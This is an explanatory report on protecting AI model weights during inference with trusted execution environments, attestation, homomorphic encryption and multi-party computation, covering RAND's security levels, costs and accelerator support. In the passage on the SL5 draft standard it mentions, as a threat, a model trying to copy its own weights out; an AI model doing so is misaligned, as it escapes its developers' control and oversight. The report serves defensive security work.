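# The practical costs of protecting AI model weights with encryption and trusted hardware

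## What it means to protect model weights while they are in use

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and the file that holds them can run to terabytes. Someone who copies that file can run the model, provided they also have its architecture (the layout of its layers), which they might be able to infer from the weights. A thief would avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the computing to train GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Weights are easier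 to defend in one respect, because they form a single digital object, whereas a company's research know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads (RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

Ordinary encryption routinely protects model weights on disk ("at rest") and on the network ("in transit"), but it doesn't protect them while the model is running. To produce an answer, a processor multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, layer after layer, and ordinary arithmetic requires the actual values. The machine therefore decrypts the weights and keeps them in readable form in its memory and in the memory of its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic) for as long as the service runs. Software with enough privilege can copy them from there. On a shared machine, that includes the hypervisor, the program that divides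 one physical computer into several virtual ones. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that, in a standard setup, the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can therefore read it.

### Who is keeping the weights from whom

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, describes three parties that usually take part when a model answers a prompt. The model owner trained the model and wants to keep the weights from everyone else. The user wants to keep their prompts and the model's answers private. The operator runs the machines and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their data. One organisation can fill two of these roles, and which roles it combines determines whom the weights need protecting from.

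In the owner's own data centre, owner and operator are the same company, so the threat is an administrator with too much access, a spy on the staff, or an intruder who has taken over a server. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. The draft would place every system that touches the weights of the most sensitive models inside "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Its list of possible insiders includes the model itself, which might try to copy itself out. Its main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose model earns more from internal work than from customers.

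In a rented cloud, the weights sit on another company's computers. The owner may want to keep them from the cloud company's administrators, from anyone who has broken into that company, and from other customers on the same hardware. Large developers have this problem with several cloud companies. By November 2025, Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and used chips of several designs, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1. Its weights are only as safe as the least secure site that holds them. Owners differ in how much they trust the cloud company. The early design in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) still relies on cloud companies to secure their buildings and hypervisors, so it mainly protects against other parties.

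The third deployment puts the model on a customer's premises or device, or at a small site near the users to cut delay. A customer who runs the model on its own machine is both user and operator, so the weights need protecting from the customer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes one way to ship such a model, in which the owner encrypts the whole software package so that it can be used only on hardware that has been verified. This looks like the hardest of the three cases, because the potential attacker has physical access to the machine and plenty of time.

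### Isolation, measurement and attestation

Two kinds of cryptography would avoid decrypting the weights at all. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a machine could compute with weights it cannot read and produce an answer that only the key holder can decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was still too immature to serve a model at the necessary scale and speed. Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares and distributes them among several computers, which compute jointly without any of them holding the whole number. The number stays secret as long as the computers' operators do not combine their shares.

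The other approach decrypts the weights, but only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region isolated by hardware. The operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's operator cannot read its memory. Running work in a TEE, with proof of what is running there, is called confidential computing. In a common design, the processor encrypts data whenever it leaves the chip for the separate memory chips, using a key that the hardware generates and holds in registers that no software can access. Anyone who reads the memory finds ciphertext, although the pattern of addresses the program accesses remains visible. The hardware also disables debugging features, which would otherwise let an outsider pause the program and inspect it.

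Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and needed specially written software. Newer ones, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, in which normal software runs much as before. AI models also need protection on the GPU, since the weights pass through its memory too, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes. The CPU still needs protection because the program that launches work on the GPU runs there and, with Nvidia's H100, handles the weights in readable form, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains. Both chips therefore need a TEE, and the link between them needs encryption.

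Isolation alone would not help an owner far away, because an operator could claim to run a TEE and run something else. The remedy starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the input changes. The hardware puts the measurement in a statement, the attestation, and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back through a secret fused into the chip to the manufacturer. A distant party can check the signature and learn which software is running on which kind of chip. (The word has looser uses. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it also to assurances about a model's accuracy or fairness.)

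### One protected start-up, step by step

Key release combines these pieces. A key service hands over the key that decrypts the weights only after checking an attestation. The sequence below simplifies the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Before it begins, the owner encrypts the weights, stores the decryption key with the key service, and tells the service which measurements to accept.

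1. The operator's machine copies the encrypted weights from storage. Untrusted software can do this, since it handles only ciphertext.
2. The machine starts the TEE. As firmware, operating system and model-loading program load in turn, the hardware hashes them and records the results as the measurement.
3. The loading program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It obtains an attestation that contains the measurement and the public key, and sends this to the key service through the operator's network.
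4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the accepted ones. If somebody has altered the loading program, the measurement differs and the service refuses.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the attestation and sends it back. The operator passes the message along but cannot open it, because the matching private key exists only inside the TEE.
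6. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the boundary and places them in the GPU's protected memory. The model starts answering requests, and only its answers should leave.

The loading program does not need to be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting any of the owner's secrets in it, since others could extract them by reverse engineering the program. They suggest a generic loader that can serve many models with few changes.

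An attestation shows which code is running, but not that the code behaves well. Gloria Z warns that a program that sends its data to an outside server destroys confidentiality without anyone breaking the hardware. Somebody therefore has to review the code inside the boundary, and they can review it more thoroughly if there is less of it. Anthropic proposes to keep only a small loader inside, which decrypts the weights and passes work to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). Most of the serving software would stay outside, where engineers can change it often without endangering the weights. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

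### Protecting weights is not the same as protecting prompts

Much of what companies sell as confidential AI protects the user's data. Cohere's *Security Model* states that its encrypted product aims to hide prompts and responses from everyone involved in serving them, including the company that supplied the model and Cohere itself. Apple, WhatsApp and Google likewise designed systems to prove to users that the company cannot see their data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting user data and protecting model weights as independent aims. A system can serve either or both, and each needs its own design.

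Protecting prompts and protecting weights differ in who checks the attestation. For prompts, the user's software checks it before sending anything, and the user also needs some way to audit the code. The owner's key service does the check for weights, before it releases the key. If an operator loads the weights into a TEE from a readable copy on an ordinary disk, the prompts may be private, but anyone who can access the disk can still take the model. Forgotten backups and readable copies left over from training expose the weights in the same way.

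Once an owner encrypts the weights and ties the key to an attestation, a single boundary can protect both the weights and users' queries. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay in favour of such systems, argues that a thief would then have to break the same protections that guard users' queries. Red Hat holds that private use of a proprietary model requires mutual attestation for this reason. Because the same encrypted memory and links carry both weights and prompts, speed measurements from a privacy product are a good guide to the slowdown from weight protection on the same hardware, but the product's security claims do not carry over as easily.

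### RAND's five security levels

The protection needed depends on the attacker. The usual scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attack a system can withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of RAND's measures for the weights |
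|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption on disk and over untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | Stronger encryption on disk, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing "when available"; hardware limits on outgoing data |
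| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices |

The definitions are weaker at the highest security levels. A system at SL1 to SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of its attackers' operations. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers' operations.

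RAND first requires confidential computing at SL4, and it sets three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attacks, which GPU TEEs did not do when RAND wrote. The weights must be encrypted with a key that is generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have already examined and that outputs nothing except the model's responses. The start-up described above fails the second condition because its key is stored in an outside service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that SL4 in effect requires moving the key service into the TEE, which is harder to build. A product can therefore offer confidential computing in the usual commercial sense without meeting RAND's conditions.

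RAND gives two options for storing weights at SL5. One is a completely isolated network, which it expected developers to use for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. The other is a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security modules that protect banks' and certificate authorities' keys. The weights would exist only inside the device's TEE, which would allow only answering prompts and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). RAND expected all production use at SL5 to run on such devices, but knew of none that existed. In 2024 it judged SL5 as a whole out of reach. The task force behind the 2026 draft standard wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, but still finds gaps in current commercial chips.

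The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was a strategic next step, and RAND called it feasible in the near term but "nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. RAND offers its security levels as guidance, not as a standard. It also treats confidential computing as one measure among many, recommending four independent layers of security for SL4 and eight for SL5. The later endorsement by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is not fully independent evidence. Pattern Labs, which co-wrote the design paper and is now called Irregular, notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the RAND report.

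### The four costs

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. A decision-maker has to estimate four costs of protecting weights in use.

Protecting weights in use slows a machine down, because encrypting data on its way between chips takes time. If protection removes a share p of the machine's output, the owner needs p/(1−p) more hardware to serve the same users, which is 11 percent more for a loss of 10 percent and 100 percent more for a loss of 50 percent. The owner must also pay for processors and accelerators that support TEEs, and Anthropic observed in 2025 that not all accelerators fully did. Updates take longer, because any change to the measured software changes the measurement, and somebody must review and approve the new version before the key service will accept it. Engineers who debug a model and researchers who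 study its inner workings often need to read the weights directly, but a TEE that outputs only the model's answers prevents this.

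## Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption appeals to owners of model weights because they don't have to trust the machine that runs the model. Since Pattern Labs and Anthropic set it aside in 2025, researchers have run a complete language model with eight billion weights on encrypted prompts, and their measurements make it possible to estimate the overhead.

### How homomorphic encryption runs a transformer

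Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass a prompt through a stack of similar layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives, called activations, by weight matrices. It also relates the prompt's tokens to one another, in a step called attention, and applies a few nonlinear functions. Most encrypted systems use CKKS, a scheme that computes with approximate decimal numbers, and must build the whole layer from three operations.

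*Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) describes the data format. The software packs up to 32,768 numbers into one vector, whose positions are called slots. It converts the vector into a polynomial with 65,536 coefficients, scales the coefficients up to preserve precision and rounds them to whole numbers. Encryption turns this polynomial into a pair of polynomials, called a ciphertext, and adds a little random noise. The coefficients can be about 1,500 bits long, far too long for ordinary processor arithmetic, so the software stores each one as a series of remainders after division by different primes. The part of a ciphertext that holds the remainders for one prime is called a limb.

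A server can add two such vectors slot by slot, multiply them slot by slot, and rotate a vector, shifting every value by the same number of slots. For addition and multiplication, one of the two vectors may be unencrypted. These operations are enough to multiply a matrix by a vector. Suppose the matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the encrypted vector is (x, y). The server multiplies the diagonal (a, d) by (x, y) to get (ax, dy). It then rotates the vector to (y, x) and multiplies it by the other diagonal (b, c) to get (by, cx). Adding the two results gives (ax + by, cx + dy), the product of the matrix and the vector.

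Real matrices have thousands of diagonals, and rotations take a lot of computation. A rotation leaves the result in a form that the original secret key can't decrypt. The server fixes this by "key switching", which is also required when multiplying two ciphertexts. Key switching uses a large public key made for that purpose, and each rotation distance needs its own key. Much of the research is therefore about avoiding rotations. For one large matrix in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, a simple row-by-row method takes 24,579 rotations, and the best method that Garimella and colleagues tested takes 272.

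CKKS has no division, square root or exponential. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to one, needs both exponentials and division. Developers replace such functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. A polynomial approximates the function well only over a limited range, and a wider range demands a higher degree and so more work. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, measured the range of inputs at every layer on sample text and widened it by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still fall outside the range, where the polynomial may be badly wrong. For softmax they shrink the scores x first, so that a polynomial on a narrow range is enough, and then undo the shrinking by repeated doubling:

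softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

Most layers need two rounds of this, and the last layer needs five.

Each multiplication also increases the noise and the scaling factor. To correct this, the server divides the ciphertext by one of its primes, which uses up a limb, so a ciphertext with a few dozen limbs allows only a few dozen multiplications in a row. Before the limbs run out, the server has to restore them by "bootstrapping", which in effect carries out the decryption procedure under encryption. One bootstrap took 19 milliseconds on an H100 in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and a transformer needs several bootstraps in every layer.

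### Which steps take the time

Matrix products usually take the largest share of the running time. In *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they took 83 percent of the running time of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018 with about 110 million weights, while bootstrapping took less than 5 percent. A typical layer of the Llama system by Fan and colleagues takes 11 seconds, with about half of that spent on matrix products and a fifth on bootstrapping.

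Nonlinear functions can slow computation more than these shares suggest, because the multiplications in their polynomials require additional bootstraps. When Garimella and colleagues removed the activation function (the nonlinear step between two weight matrices) from one part of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the time for that part fell from 62 to 15 seconds per layer. Training the model from scratch without these functions also raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 2.69 to 3.38.

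Most of the chip's work is a transform that speeds up polynomial multiplication. After applying known remedies for slow memory, Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026) found in *FHECore* that this transform took 66 percent of the running time across four encrypted programs on an A100, the Nvidia GPU that preceded the H100. Without such remedies, the processor mostly waits for data. Garimella and colleagues counted only about one arithmetic operation for every ten bytes fetched. Encrypting the weights greatly increases the amount of data to fetch.

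### Why these systems do not protect the weights

The systems above all encrypt only the prompt and leave the weights readable on the server. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and state that they do not protect them. A thief who broke into such a server could copy the model as easily as from an ordinary one. The published speeds therefore reflect the slowdown from encrypting prompts alone, and hiding the weights would slow the model at least as much.

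To hide the weights, the owner has to encrypt them before they reach the server. Leaving the prompt readable would then save very little computation, because every activation after the first layer depends on encrypted weights and is itself a ciphertext. All later layers therefore multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. Existing systems do this mainly in attention, where they multiply two sets of activations together.

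Figures from Fan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much encrypting the weights would slow the computation. For a prompt of 128 tokens, one layer of Llama 3 8B performs about 28 billion multiplications of weights by activations, and these took 5.3 seconds. The two attention products, which multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, need only about 0.13 billion multiplications but took 0.8 seconds, about 30 times as long per multiplication. If the same ratio held for the weight matrices, the weight products alone would take about an hour and a half for the whole model, compared with about six minutes for the entire computation with readable weights. The ratio may well be too high, since small attention matrices make poor use of large ciphertexts and nobody had reason to optimise for encrypted weights. But the estimate leaves out the time to fetch the encrypted weights.

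Encrypting the weights also rules out some shortcuts. Fan and colleagues describe an earlier system that accepts 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128 and processes the rest unencrypted. This works only because the server can read the weights.

The model's output is also encrypted, and the key that decrypts it would decrypt the weights too, so neither the server's operator nor the user can have that key. The owner, or a machine the owner trusts, must therefore decrypt the output of every request. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the next input, so in the straightforward design the key holder has to respond once per token. Decryption takes little compute, and the key holder's machine could be small and closely guarded, but a model on a customer's premises could not run without a connection to that machine.

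The key holder must also be sure of what it is decrypting. The privacy papers generally assume a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees. A thief who controls the server could instead submit the encrypted weights as if they were answers. If the key holder returned all 32,768 values in each ciphertext, about 244,000 requests would reveal the eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B. If it returned only the chosen token, each request would leak at most about 17 bits, and the theft would take more than seven billion requests. The key holder could also demand a cryptographic proof that the server computed the answer correctly, but this would require more computation.

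Program obfuscation would remove the need for a key holder. It rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can learn how it works. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this fully for every program. Cryptographers have since designed a weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. The known general constructions need far more computation than homomorphic encryption, and implementations have handled only very small functions, far smaller than a transformer.

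Even a practical obfuscator would solve only part of an owner's problem. Anyone could run the obfuscated model, so a thief who copied the file could use it without seeing the weights. Obfuscation might stop the thief from retraining the model or studying its internals, but the owner could not block its use because no key holder would be needed to run it.

### How much storage encrypted weights need

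A typical ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and each coefficient takes up 24 limbs of 8 bytes. The ciphertext therefore takes up 2 × 65,536 × 24 × 8 bytes, or about 25 MB, and holds 32,768 values. Each value occupies 768 bytes, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary 16-bit weight. The eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B would grow from 16 GB to about 6 TB.

These parameters are consistent with published ones. Garimella and colleagues give 65,536 coefficients of roughly 1,500 bits as typical for secure and realistic computation, and 24 limbs of just over 62 bits each total about 1,500 bits. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System*, use 16 MiB ciphertexts, with which the model would take up about 4 TB. With the 40 MB ciphertexts that Gong and colleagues use, it would take up nearly 10 TB.

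An owner could halve the 6 TB by storing two weights in each slot. CKKS slots hold complex numbers, so one weight can go in the real part and another in the imaginary part. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this packing to halve some of its traffic. Weights also need fewer limbs if the server multiplies them late in the cycle between two bootstraps. With six limbs instead of 24, and one value per slot, the model would take 1.5 TB.

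Other features of real systems increase the total. In the first layout that Fan and colleagues tried, the weights of a single layer took up 425,984 packed objects, although they would have fit in about 6,700. The layout needed the same weights in many different arrangements. Because the weights were readable, the server could generate each arrangement when it was needed. With encrypted weights, it would have to store the copies or produce them through computationally intensive rotations.

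Llama 3 8B would take up 6 TB when encrypted, filling the memory of 77 H100s, while the unencrypted version fits on one. An encrypted model with a trillion weights would need 768 TB.

### Measured speeds

The table gives recent results, all with readable weights. The Llama and BERT rows cover only prefill, the phase in which a model reads the prompt. For a rough comparison, the table gives the total time divided by the number of prompt tokens.

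| Source | Model | Hardware | Prompt | Total time | Time per prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 128 tokens | 366 s | 2.9 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 128 tokens | 94.5 s | 0.74 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | 128 tokens | 21.6 s | 0.17 s |
| Gong and colleagues | BERT-Base | Four A100 | 128 tokens | 193 s | 1.5 s |
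| Gong and colleagues | BERT-Base | Four A100 | 2,048 tokens | 5,036 s | 2.5 s |
| Garimella and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward part of one layer | CPU | One token | About 15 min | About 15 min |

The last row comes from general-purpose software running without a GPU. In that study, one attention product for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, took about five more minutes. GPT-2 was faster, taking 16 seconds per token for the feed-forward part of a layer. Garimella and colleagues concluded that private inference needs new ways to encode the data before it can become practical.

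Encryption seems to reduce accuracy very little, although the evidence is limited. BERT-Base classified 92.3 percent of sentences correctly in a standard sentiment test. You and colleagues report that the final internal values of Llama 3 8B deviated by 0.035 percent. Fan and colleagues tested their polynomial substitutes without encryption on eight short text samples, and perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They report no perplexity for the encrypted model, only that three encrypted runs on a single prompt all produced the expected next token.

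An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB per second, so it needs about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of ordinary weights once, and should take around 10 milliseconds in all to process a 128-token prompt. On that estimate, the system by You and colleagues is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference on the same chip, and the one by Fan and colleagues is nearly 40,000 times slower. Daksha and colleagues cite a general range of 100 to 100,000 times for computation on encrypted data. Slowdowns from TEEs are normally stated in percent. In those terms, a 10,000-fold slowdown is a 99.99 percent loss of throughput, and an owner would need about 10,000 GPUs to do the work of one.

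Using more GPUs shortens the wait but raises the cost per prompt. In tests by You et al., going from one H100 to eight cut the time from 94.5 to 25.3 seconds and more than doubled the total GPU time.

None of these systems has a measured time per generated token. Generating an answer requires another pass through the whole model for each token. A single token's 4,096 activations fill only an eighth of one ciphertext, so a pass for one token would probably take much more than 1/128 as long as a pass for 128 tokens.

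### Splitting the weights among several computers

Secure multi-party computation avoids the large ciphertexts. In the simplest version, two computers each hold one share of a secret number, and the shares add up to that number. With arithmetic modulo 100, the number 5 might be split into 62 and 43, since 62 + 43 = 105, which equals 5 modulo 100. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares without sending anything to the other.

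Multiplication requires communication. Zhu and colleagues describe the standard method, which uses random numbers a and b and their product c = ab, all prepared in advance and also split into shares. To multiply the secrets x and y, the computers reveal the differences α = x − a and β = y − b to each other. These give nothing away, because a and b are random and nobody knows them. The product is then

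xy = c + αb + βa + αβ

and each computer can work out its own share of it. The computers have to wait for each other's messages at every step that depends on an earlier product, and each such exchange is called a round. They also need an interactive step to round the result to its original precision.

Many of these systems involve only a client and a server. In the hybrid design by Zhu and colleagues, the server holds the unencrypted model and computes the matrix products homomorphically on the client's encrypted data. The client and server then use multi-party computation for softmax and the other nonlinear functions, which avoids bootstrapping. The weights stay secret from the client, as they do when a company offers a model over the internet, but a thief who gained access to the server could still read them.

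Hiding weights from the operators means splitting every weight among computers under separate control. Storage is a minor problem. With 64-bit shares, each of two computers would hold 64 GB for Llama 3 8B, which is four times the ordinary size but only about 1% of 6 TB. The traffic for the weight matrices is also tolerable, because the computers can mask the weights once, reuse the result, and afterwards exchange only masked activations, about 7 MB per token in each direction. For each request, they also need fresh prepared random numbers, from a trusted helper or from further cryptography.

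The nonlinear functions are harder because they consist of many small steps in sequence. If each layer needs 30 rounds of messages, a model with 32 layers needs about 1,000 rounds per token. Two computers in neighbouring buildings might complete a round in a millisecond, so they would spend about one second per token waiting. If they are on different continents and need 100 milliseconds per round, they would wait more than a minute and a half. An owner who moves the computers farther apart to make a joint break-in less likely therefore also makes the model slower.

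The best-known result for a large model dates from 2023. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues) reported that three computers took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, which is nearly the same size as Llama 3 8B. An ordinary GPU generates a token with such a model in a few milliseconds, so the slowdown is again a factor of tens of thousands.

Later designs are more efficient. One by Zhu and colleagues sent 1.4 to 30 times less data than three earlier hybrid systems and ran 1.3 to 9.8 times faster. On BERT-Base, it also outperformed two purely homomorphic systems by factors of 1.9 and 3.5, with accuracy close to the unencrypted model's on selected language tests. The largest model they tested was BERT-large, which has roughly 340 million weights.

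How well this protects the weights depends on how hard it is for an attacker to collect all the shares. Keeping them on two machines in one data centre under the same administrators would offer little protection against an insider. Splitting them between two cloud companies is better, but an intelligence agency might break into both, perhaps through the same flaw if they run the same software. If the owner operated one of the computers itself, a thief would also have to break into the owner's site. But that computer would have to do a full share of the work for every token, so the owner would need its own large installation alongside the rented one.

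### How far better software and special chips could close the gap

Software has improved very quickly. THOR, an earlier homomorphic system, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100. A newer system by You et al. takes 24.6 seconds on the same type of chip, making it about 24 times faster. Fan et al. made their Llama system 4.5 times faster than a version that arranged the data as THOR does, largely by reusing prepared weights instead of preparing them repeatedly. Researchers are evidently still finding large inefficiencies, so the figures in the table will probably become outdated.

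Chips designed for encrypted computation could be much faster than GPUs. According to Chen and colleagues, GPU software ran encrypted programs up to 2,800 times faster than a CPU, and a simulated specialized chip called Sharp ran them about 100,000 times faster. Sharp would classify an image with a small network in 99 milliseconds, compared with 4.9 seconds on an A100 GPU. It would complete a simple training task in 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 220 on the GPU. Sharp would therefore be about 50 to 90 times as fast as the GPU on these tasks.

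These simulations assume that the data is already on or next to the chip. When Chen and colleagues modelled fetching keys and ciphertexts from elsewhere, Sharp became 2.6 to 5.5 times slower with fast memory beside the chip and up to 357 times slower with disks across a network. GPUs became up to 22 times slower. For Sharp to keep 80 percent of its ideal speed with ordinary server memory, 96 percent of the data it needs would have to be on the chip. Encrypted weights are about the worst case for this, because every pass through the model uses all of them and no chip can hold terabytes. Over a disk connection of 64 GiB per second, the fastest that Chen and colleagues considered, reading 6 TB takes about 90 seconds, however fast the arithmetic is. An operator could spread this loading time over many users by serving them in the same pass, or keep the weights in the memory of dozens of chips.

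A smaller step than building separate chips would be to add circuits for homomorphic encryption to ordinary GPUs. Daksha and colleagues say that separate chips take years and millions of dollars to develop, and the algorithms may change in the meantime. In their simulation, the added circuits made whole encrypted programs 2.1 times faster and enlarged the chip by 2.4 percent. But GPU makers are moving towards the short, imprecise numbers that suit AI, whereas homomorphic encryption needs exact arithmetic on long ones.

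If a special chip sped up the best single-GPU result for Llama 3 8B by the full factor of 50 to 90, which is a generous assumption, a 128-token prompt would take one to two seconds. That is still at least 100 times the ordinary time, and the weights would still be readable. Encrypting them would also require multiplications that take more compute, terabytes of data and a key holder. An owner who wants to serve a large model in the next few years and keep its weights secret from the operator therefore has to decrypt them somewhere, and trusted hardware is the practical choice.

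## The hardware a fully protected deployment needs

Trusted hardware protects weights only when several products, often from different manufacturers, work together. The server needs a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines, an accelerator with its own protected mode, and encrypted links between the chips. The firmware and driver versions must support protection when used together, and the owner needs an attestation service that covers both the CPU and the accelerator. Many accelerators don't meet these conditions, and those that meet them lose functions that large AI services rely on.

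### Fitting the parts together

On Nvidia systems, the CPU must support Intel TDX or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. They recommend AMD's newer version, SEV-SNP, because it also guards against memory tampering. In protected mode, the GPU disables its debugging port and blocks the paths a server's remote-management controller could use to reach customer data.

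A GPU normally reads data directly from the CPU's memory, but a confidential virtual machine blocks devices from accessing its memory. Current systems work around this with a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both the CPU and the GPU can access. The driver inside the virtual machine encrypts the data and writes it to the buffer. The GPU then copies the data into its own protected memory and decrypts it. The operator can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.

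Nvidia supports only some combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and protected mode, which its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists. The matrix also warns that operators who install version 1.8.0 of the firmware for Hopper servers can't return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. Newer releases of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, can normally run on somewhat older drivers, but not in protected mode, according to the *Secure AI Operations Guide* by Nvidia (2025). Operators therefore have to update CUDA and the driver together. The guide also warns that some versions of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, have a fault that makes the server need twice as much memory as it gives to its virtual machines.

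Attestation has to cover both chips. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe how this works with Intel TDX and Nvidia's Hopper GPUs:

1. The virtual machine obtains a report of its measurements from the CPU and passes it to a signing program on the same server. This program runs in a TEE of its own and has a key that Intel has certified.
2. The distant party checks the signature using certificates from an Intel online service.
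3. A program inside the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns its own measurements together with that number, which shows that the answer is fresh, and signs them with a key that leads back to an identity built into the chip.
4. The program asks one Nvidia service whether the GPU's certificates are still valid. It downloads the correct measurements for that driver and firmware from another, and compares them with the GPU's.

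Schambach and colleagues add a check on the AI application itself before their key service releases any secrets. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, and a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Attesting only the virtual machine would leave its secrets exposed to that administrator.

Intel's and Nvidia's online services are harder to rely on in the isolated networks that RAND and the SL5 task force propose for the most sensitive weights. Nvidia's Trust Outpost software stores reference measurements and certificate data locally, which reduces the need for a connection. However, the local copy may lack recent revocations until someone refreshes it.

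### Native support and bridged accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe native support as one of two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected boundary. The accelerator isolates the work, decrypts the weights only in its own memory and produces attestations. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so the CPU just passes ciphertext along and needs no TEE. Nvidia's GPUs use a looser version with two TEEs, in which the CPU decrypts the weights in its own TEE and re-encrypts them for the GPU. A flaw in either chip can therefore expose the weights.

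The alternative is to connect an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the CPU. The hardware might reserve some CPU cores for the TEE and let only those cores reach the accelerator. Or the owner can treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, with the accelerator inside it. The second option is simpler but adds an entire operating system and its services to the trusted computing base.

In a bridged design, the CPU sends the weights to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the design "not airtight" for this reason and warn of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces such as timing. Someone with access to the server could also tap the connection and record the model as it loads. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe analysers that can do this as quite common in the industry for PCIe, the standard connection between CPUs and accelerators. The accelerator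 would also need encrypted memory, internal isolation and a way to switch off debugging, which an ordinary chip may lack. A bridged accelerator may be adequate against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but it is a poor choice for a model on a customer's premises.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their analysis. These links matter a great deal for a large model, because a model spread over several chips sends intermediate results across them at every layer.

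### Which chips qualify in late 2026

Only Nvidia clearly offers native support. The entries for AMD, Google and Amazon come from elsiejang1's early 2026 survey of public documents, so a buyer should ask those companies whether anything has changed.

| Accelerator | Native protected mode | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
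| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |
| Nvidia Rubin | Yes | Encrypted across 72 GPUs, according to Nvidia |
| AMD Instinct | No, but AMD supports bridging over an encrypted link | No protection documented |
| Google TPU | No | No protection documented |
| AWS Trainium | No | No protection documented |

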